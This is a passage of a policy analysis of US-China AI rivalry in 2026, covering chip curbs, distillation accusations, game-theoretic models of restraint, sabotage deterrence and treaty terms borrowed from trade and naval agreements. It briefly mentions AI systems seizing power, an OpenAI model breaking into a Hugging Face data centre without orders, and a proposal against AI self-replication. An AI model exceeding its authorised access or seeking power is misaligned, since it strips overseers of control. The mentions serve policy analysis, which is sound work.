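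China treated the rule as a breach of trust. Its foreign ministry called it economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which understanding it meant. They may have meant one from the September summit, where, by Wang's account, the presidents said that the two countries should not "guard against each other" on AI. Such a vague principle is easy to endorse, but it leaves the two sides free to disagree about whether a particular policy breaches it.

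The dispute did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, where the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The dispute could still make a later deal harder, because China has less reason to make concessions for an understanding on chips if it doubts that the United States will stick to it.

Access to chips is also a weaker bargaining tool than it was. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. An American offer to sell more chips in exchange for limits on AI would appeal less to a government that is already trying to do without American chips.

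### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models since January 2025. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

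Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also reports that an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The September accusation came about two weeks before Xi's visit and probably damaged trust, but it did not stop the talks. Kratsios had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI in a memo before the May summit, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), and the presidents still agreed to hold a dialogue.

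In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry condemned the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order came six weeks after the distillation accusation, but timing alone is weak evidence that the accusation led to the order. Several US agencies had already barred DeepSeek in early 2025 over data security.

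The distillation accusation also weakens a common argument against slowing down. As in Gan's model, the more Chinese companies rely on copying, the harder it would be for them to pull ahead of a leader that had stopped.

### How China received the calls to slow down

In September, the heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Chinese officials dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's feature Pacing the Frontier. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

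Guo was probably reacting as much to how Amodei had made the case as to the idea of slowing down. Amodei's essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Even a Chinese official who thought pacing AI was wise could hardly welcome a proposal that came with that warning. Guo's remarks do not indicate whether China would accept an equal limit on both countries.

Other Chinese statements are more favorable to cooperation, though not specifically to a slowdown. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, and the commerce ministry says that China gives development and security equal weight. In an analysis of the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Some Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where they joined Western researchers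 in proposing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would restrict the most dangerous kind of progress, but the scientists were not speaking for their government.

The American government was no more receptive. Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China gives up little by calling for cooperation as long as the United States refuses, so Xi's position does not show what China would sign.

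### Would restraint serve both countries?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power.
- Whoever controls AI could misuse it to dominate others.
- A country that expects to lose the race could start a war to stop it.
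- Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse.
- People could gradually hand over control to AI because competition pushes them to.

Better technical methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly address only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and working institutions, which governments cannot speed up as easily as research. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that finds a dangerous model helps only if someone is willing to stop.

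To allow for these risks, the paper lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. A single encounter is still a prisoner's dilemma. If the game were repeated, the lowest δ that supports cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. (The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the size of this change is illustrative.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma also depends on winning being worth less than it appears. They argue that a country might dominate a rival whose AI is 15 steps behind, but not one that is a single step behind. A large lead would be hard to keep. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, on which only the top level can stop the most determined state hackers, so a rival that falls behind can steal or sabotage the leader's models.

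Advocates of racing reply that the United States must not risk being wrong about this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. On this view, China could sign an agreement and continue development in secret, and the United States would find out too late.

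In the running example, this is a claim that S, the payoff from holding back while the rival advances, is far below 0.6. At δ = 0.5, if S were −3, the United States would need to be 83 per cent sure that China would cooperate, instead of 33 per cent. The incentive to cheat would be no greater, but mistaken trust would do much more harm.

This is a good argument against an agreement that relies on trust, but a poor one for racing regardless of what China does. The case for racing depends on the United States winning and keeping control of what it builds. If American models are as easy to steal as both sides of the debate tend to assume, racing also gives China better models. Theft could undermine an agreement too, because a country could keep to a limit on training while stealing models trained elsewhere. Better security would therefore help the United States whether it races or cooperates.

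Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's 2025 claim that no race to AGI was yet under way is less convincing than their other arguments. Trump's remarks since then make it harder to believe of the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of restraint that needs no treaty. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's AI projects. It could start by secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because both states could do this, neither would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the relationship between the great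 powers. To make it more stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what they are doing, and make clear how they would escalate.

The threat of sabotage can deter a breakout with less monitoring than the threat to race, because sabotage would leave the cheating state worse off. In Gan's game, the threat to race deters a breakout only if the chance of catching it in time is at least 32 per cent. If sabotage reduced the cheating state's payoff to 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance would be enough. The threat of sabotage also works for a country too far behind to win a race.

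However, an attack on an innocent rival does far more damage than a needless period of racing, and false alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence services detect 80 per cent of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without a bid. About 70 per cent of their warnings would then be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

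The signs of a bid for dominance are also unusually ambiguous. A new data centre could run a chatbot or train a superintelligence. Because AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious moment to attack. DeepSeek surprised American investors with a model that anyone could download, and governments could misjudge a secret model even more badly.

A country could also mistake an accident for sabotage. If an American model broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, China might conclude that the United States had attacked, and retaliate.

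Such a conflict could turn nuclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help a country find its rival's nuclear weapons or disable the systems that control them, leaving a government under attack little time to decide whether to strike back. They still consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing. Sabotage might meet that standard if it responded to an unmistakable bid for dominance, but would not if it were based on a disputed intelligence report.

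The incident channel could be most useful in such a crisis. A government that found foreign code in one of its data centres could ask the other side about it before retaliating, if both had agreed in advance that such a discovery counted as an incident.

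## Terms that help an agreement survive shocks

An incident channel is one of several terms that parties can include in an agreement to help it survive a shock. They can also let a party exceed the limits temporarily in return for a concession, reopen the terms on a set date, raise everyone's limits when an outsider advances, or match the response to the size of the breach. All of these terms make the agreement more flexible, but each also gives a party a way to disguise cheating.

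### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations for a time without breaking the agreement. Almost all trade agreements have one. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why by modeling two governments that set trade barriers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, domestic firms press each government for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press. Eventually the pressure outweighs the threat of retaliation, and an agreement without an escape clause collapses.

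An escape clause lets a government under heavy pressure raise its trade barriers temporarily, provided it pays a visible penalty, and then return to cooperation. Its partner does not retaliate, because it may need the clause itself one day. The government pays because refusing would count as a breach and end cooperation, so an international body only has to check the payment and tell the others, not collect it.

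Governments use an escape clause all the time if the penalty for using it is too low, and abandon the agreement if the penalty is too high. Suppose that in the running example, with δ at 0.5, each party has a 10 per cent chance per period of coming under pressure that raises T from 3.2 to 4.7, and that the two never come under pressure together. Without a clause, a party under pressure breaks the agreement, so the agreement ends in the fifth period on average. With a clause, that party can pay its rival a penalty and stay in. The penalty must be at least 0.7, or parties would use the clause in ordinary periods too, and at most 1.53, or a party under pressure would rather leave. Within that range, the agreement is worth 5.06 to each party instead of 4.55.

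Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach. Parties in Fearon's bargaining model would have less reason to hold out for better terms if they could later depart from the agreed terms for a known penalty.

A partner usually cannot see how much pressure a government is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, show that an escape clause governments can use freely is then worthless, because every government will claim to be under pressure. They consider three ways to discourage false claims. The rules can set the emergency tariff so high that only a government under real pressure would want it, require a payment to the partner, or make the government wait before it uses the clause again.

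A waiting period restrains only patient parties. In the example above, suppose a party can use the clause without penalty but loses it permanently after misusing it. At δ = 0.5, losing the clause lowers the party's payoff by only 0.14, far less than the 0.7 it gains from the misuse. At δ = 0.9, the loss is 1.98, which is enough to deter misuse.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) combines several of these conditions. Under its *Agreement on Safeguards*, a country may restrict imports of a product when a surge seriously injures a domestic industry. The restriction can last four years, or eight with an extension, and the country must gradually loosen it if it runs for more than a year. Normally the country cannot restrict the product again for as long as the first restriction lasted, and for at least two years. It should also offer its trading partners compensation. If they cannot agree on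 compensation, the partners may withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions, though not in the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules.

Governments have often avoided the compensation that safeguard measures require. Between 1987 and 1994, under the older rules, they took 18 safeguard measures and more than 700 antidumping measures, according to Bown (2002). An antidumping duty also restricts imports, but the government that imposes it accuses the exporter of selling unfairly cheaply and so owes no compensation. Requiring compensation for the use of an escape clause therefore matters only if governments have no easier way out of their commitments. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a government could exceed its limit without owing compensation by citing national security.

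### Limits that move with the temptation

Parties can avoid arguing about who is under pressure if the agreed limit depends on something everyone can see. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1988) applies Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning about cartel prices to tariffs. A large country that taxes imports forces foreign sellers to accept a lower price, and it gains more from this when it imports more. The threat of a trade war can hold tariffs at zero as long as trade stays below a certain volume. Above that volume, the countries have to let tariffs rise in proportion to the excess, which reduces both trade and the temptation to cheat.

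Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, tested this on American antidumping and safeguard duties against 49 countries from 1997 to 2006. A new antidumping duty was 35 per cent more likely when imports from a country had grown unusually fast (by one standard deviation). It was 76 per cent less likely for products whose imports normally fluctuated more, which also fits the theory, because a surge in a volatile market is less exceptional. These results held after accounting for the political influence of the industries concerned. They show that protection rises when the theory predicts, but not that trade agreements would have collapsed without that protection.

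A moving limit handles economic shocks better than an escape clause when the cause is public, such as a surge of investment in AI. It does not help with a secret breakthrough, because it cannot adjust to a temptation that only one party knows about.

### Short agreements

Parties that cannot tell how an agreement will suit them in ten years can sign it for three. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a fixed term can make a promise more credible, because each party only has to find the terms worth keeping until the next negotiation. The evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. In about 60 per cent of them, the parties were highly uncertain about how the agreement would work out, and statistical tests strongly support the claim that such parties prefer fixed terms. Koremenos (2020) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that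 over 80 per cent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

In Koremenos's sample, which covers four fields, the typical agreement has an end date and no escape clause. This contradicts Rosendorff and Milner's remark that end dates and planned renegotiation are more burdensome than escape clauses and therefore less common, though the remark may be true of trade.

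The coffee agreements show how renegotiation can help cooperation survive a shift of power. In 1962 coffee exporters accepted quotas to support the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. A fixed term accommodated both groups because the quotas could be renegotiated when it ended. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over the series of agreements.

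The same series also shows the danger that some members will lose an agreement they still need. In July 1989 the members could not agree on new quotas and suspended them, and the price of coffee fell sharply. Koremenos regards the end of the quotas as a success, because the United States had joined to keep Latin America stable during the Cold War and no longer needed to. Exporters who depended on the price, however, were left without the quotas.

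An expiry date can weaken an agreement early, because parties that doubt it will be renewed may stop complying before it ends. A treaty can also lapse without anyone deciding that an arms race is better, as New START showed. One remedy is to keep the old limits in force for a fixed time while the parties negotiate. This prevents an accidental collapse, but it also lets a party that likes the old terms stall.

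*Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier model of agreement flexibility, finds that frequent renegotiation is also less useful when results are noisy. Parties learn less from experience when luck explains much of what happened, and they may change good terms after a bad year.

### Escalator clauses

An escalator clause raises members' limits when a country outside the agreement builds more than those limits allow. This addresses the fear that members will all fall behind an outsider if they keep to the limits.

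The 1930 London treaty limited the smaller warships of Britain, the United States and Japan, but not those of France and Italy. A clause let any of the three exceed its limit in a category if it felt threatened by construction in that category outside the three, and the other two could then expand in proportion. Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan then wanted to take part of its matching increase in submarines. The United States objected, and Japan formally used the clause to keep 15,000 tons of over-age submarines, according to *Naval Freedom*, a January 1937 newspaper report on Papers Past. The treaty had expired by the time of the report.

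The 1936 treaty between Britain, France and the United States had two such mechanisms, one of them automatic. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 if any country that had signed the 1922 treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it. The United States switched to 16-inch guns, but Britain had already started battleships with 14-inch guns and had to finish them that way.

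The other mechanism required a decision. If a non-member built a ship above the limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its security required, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. It had to notify the others and consult them first. British diplomats feared that using this clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a 1937 telegram in the Office of the Historian's collection.

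Time reported that in early 1938 the three members heard Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. Japan would not confirm or deny it. After three months of talks, the members raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being. France had said it would not exceed 35,000 unless another European power did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. The clause therefore prevented a complete abandonment of limits in Europe.

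The matched response achieved little against Japan. The *Yamato* was already under construction and displaced about 64,000 tons, but the members were responding to a rumour that understated its displacement by 18,000 tons. The first American ship built to the new limit entered service in 1943, more than a year after the *Yamato*. A matched response works only if the members know what they are matching and can build it in time.

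OpenAI's and Google's clauses about rivals work like the naval escalator clause, but without the three months of consultation. They also relax safeguards, whereas the naval clause relaxed only the limits on ship size. An AI agreement could raise the permitted level of capability when an outsider catches up and still require the same safety tests at each level.

### Consultation

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in private, usually twice a year, to discuss suspicious conduct. Three disputes from the 1970s show how it dealt with ambiguous evidence:

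- American satellites saw new Soviet silos that could have held illegal missiles. Soviet officials said that they were launch-control bunkers, and later intelligence convinced the United States that this was true.
- The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against long-range missiles, which the treaty banned. After American officials raised the matter, the activity stopped.
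- The Soviet Union complained that American shelters over missile silos hid them from satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

The first case was a false alarm, and building more missiles in response would have punished an innocent rival. In the second, the Soviet Union could stop without admitting anything, which a public accusation would have made harder. The commission had much less success with the Soviet Union's illegal radar. Talks can clear up a misunderstanding, but they don't give a deliberately cheating government a new reason to stop.

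*Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) models a cartel of two firms in a market like Green and Porter's. The firms can meet to show each other records of past production, but they risk a fine if the authorities discover the meeting. If the fine is not too large, meeting is most profitable for firms of intermediate patience, because very patient firms can deter cheating without records and very impatient ones would cheat even if the records exposed them.

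Real cartels used this method. Members of the choline chloride cartel met every six months to compare sales, and the European chemical trade association could verify the figures. Mouraviev also cites a study of the American Sugar Institute, whose meetings exposed cheats and cleared wrongly suspected firms. The model depends on records that nobody can forge, so meter readings and training records could play that role in an AI agreement only if the accused party could not alter them.

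### Proportionate response

Real responses to a breach are often much milder than the grim trigger. Trade law allows the injured party only to withdraw equivalent concessions, and Rosendorff and Milner note that governments rarely go even that far. The next table compares three responses in the running example. In the one-sided response, the party that broke the agreement holds back for one period while its rival advances. "Joint loss" is the two parties' combined loss if the alarm was false.

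| Response | Detection needed at δ = 0.5 | Detection needed at δ = 0.9 | Joint loss at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent racing | 47% | 5% | 27.0 |
| One period of racing | 93% | 52% | 2.7 |
| One-sided, one period | 74% | 41% | 1.1 |

The one-sided response deters better than a period of joint racing and wastes less, because the injured party gains while the violator loses. The violator will accept it at these values of δ, since one period of S is better than losing the agreement. But it requires much better monitoring than a permanent threat. It also assumes that the injured party can catch up, so it does not work against a breakout that would bring a decisive lead.

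In 1995, George Downs and David Rocke gave a political argument for mild punishments. As Rosendorff and Milner summarise it, leaders who are unsure what domestic groups will demand of them prefer treaties with shorter punishments, even though such treaties sustain less cooperation. A leader who may have to break the rules later does not want that breach to destroy the treaty, and in return tolerates some violations by others.

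This argument applies well to treaties whose violations do limited damage. But Downs and Rocke warned the next year, in an article with Peter Barsoom, that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. An agreement to slow AI development would require a lot. An escape clause also has an advantage over tolerating violations, because a party under pressure must declare what it is doing and accept a penalty.

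### A design for an AI agreement

Suppose two governments agree to limit how fast their companies advance the capabilities of AI. Their payoffs are those of the running example and δ is 0.7. In each period, monitors raise a false alarm with a probability of 10 per cent if both comply, and detect a breach with a probability of 50 per cent. The agreement has five terms:

- After an alarm, the flagged site stops training while officials examine its records.
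- If they cannot explain the alarm, both countries race for a fixed number of periods.
- A party may exceed the limit for one period if it declares this in advance and compensates the other.
- The permitted capability rises if both governments confirm that an outsider has passed it.
- Either government may reopen the terms once every few years, and the old limits apply during the talks.

The first shock is a false alarm. Without consultation, deterring cheating would take three periods of racing after each alarm, and the agreement would be worth 2.30 per period. If officials can explain 80 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, two periods are enough and the value rises to 2.47. But if officials also accept excuses for 40 per cent of the real alarms, deterring cheating takes four periods. An agreement that set the punishment at two would then no longer deter cheating, and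 the drop in alarms would look like better compliance.

Next, a company in one country discovers a far more efficient training method, which raises that country's T to 5.0 for one period. The country can now gain 2.5 by breaking the limit and will certainly do so. It will break the limit openly, by paying for the escape clause, only if the price is no higher than the expected punishment for a concealed breach. The price must also be at least 0.7, or both governments would falsely claim breakthroughs. The table shows the range of prices that meet both conditions when officials can explain 80 per cent of the false alarms.

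| Racing after an unexplained alarm | Expected loss from a concealed breach | Workable price of escape | Value per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.84 | 0.70–0.84 | 2.47 |
| 5 periods | 1.35 | 0.70–1.35 | 2.44 |
| Permanent | 1.60 | 0.70–1.60 | 2.43 |

Leniency towards concealed breaches therefore undermines the escape clause. If the punishment for a concealed breach is only two periods of racing, a small error in setting the clause's price would either let everyone use it freely or make it useless. Five periods leave much more room for error and lower the agreement's value by only about 0.02 per period, so the agreement should punish concealed breaches more harshly than declared ones.

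Compensation is harder to arrange in AI than in trade. If the country that is ahead shares its new method, the other catches up, but both then move further beyond what their safety research can handle. Paying in money, or in chips for uses other than training, would avoid this. If a single period's advance could give one country a decisive lead, no later payment would matter, and the agreement would depend on stopping the training run in time.

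The third shock is an election. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models negotiations under this threat. Five periods of racing deter cheating before the vote if the chance that the next government will leave the agreement is at most 48 per cent. With two periods, the limit is 16 per cent.

Suppose the new government takes office and values mutual restraint at 2.0 instead of 2.5, so it would cheat under the old terms. The other side can keep it in the agreement by giving up between 0.16 and 0.34 per period, and the right to reopen the terms lets the two sides arrange this before either acts. But once concessions are available, every new government has a reason to say it dislikes the agreement. Limiting how often a government can reopen the terms reduces this problem, but an election may then fall just after the opportunity has passed.

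### How a cheat could use these terms

A government could abuse the escalator by helping a developer in a third country pass the limit, then asking for a higher limit at home. To prevent this, the parties would have to investigate where the outsider got its chips and methods before raising the limit. The inquiry would take time, and an outsider that advanced on its own may pull ahead of both parties while they wait.

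Consultation also uses up the response window. In Gan's example, a two-month inquiry would shorten the life of the agreement by about eight months if the honest country waited for the result before restarting. Stopping work at the flagged site avoids most of this loss if the breach is happening there, but does not help if the site is a decoy.

The escape clause weakens as the agreement nears a renewal that might fail, because a party pays the clause's price only to preserve future cooperation. If the punishment is five periods of racing, no price works just before a renewal that has more than a 48 per cent chance of failing. A party that made a breakthrough in those months would probably keep it secret.

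A cheating party could also use the terms one after another. It could secretly train beyond the limit, offer explanations when monitors notice, and declare a breakthrough once the explanations run out. It would then face only the consequences of an open departure, even though it had hidden the violation. The parties can block this by refusing the escape clause to anyone already under inquiry for the same conduct. However, that rule would also deny the clause to an honest government whose company makes a real discovery while inspectors are looking into a false alarm.
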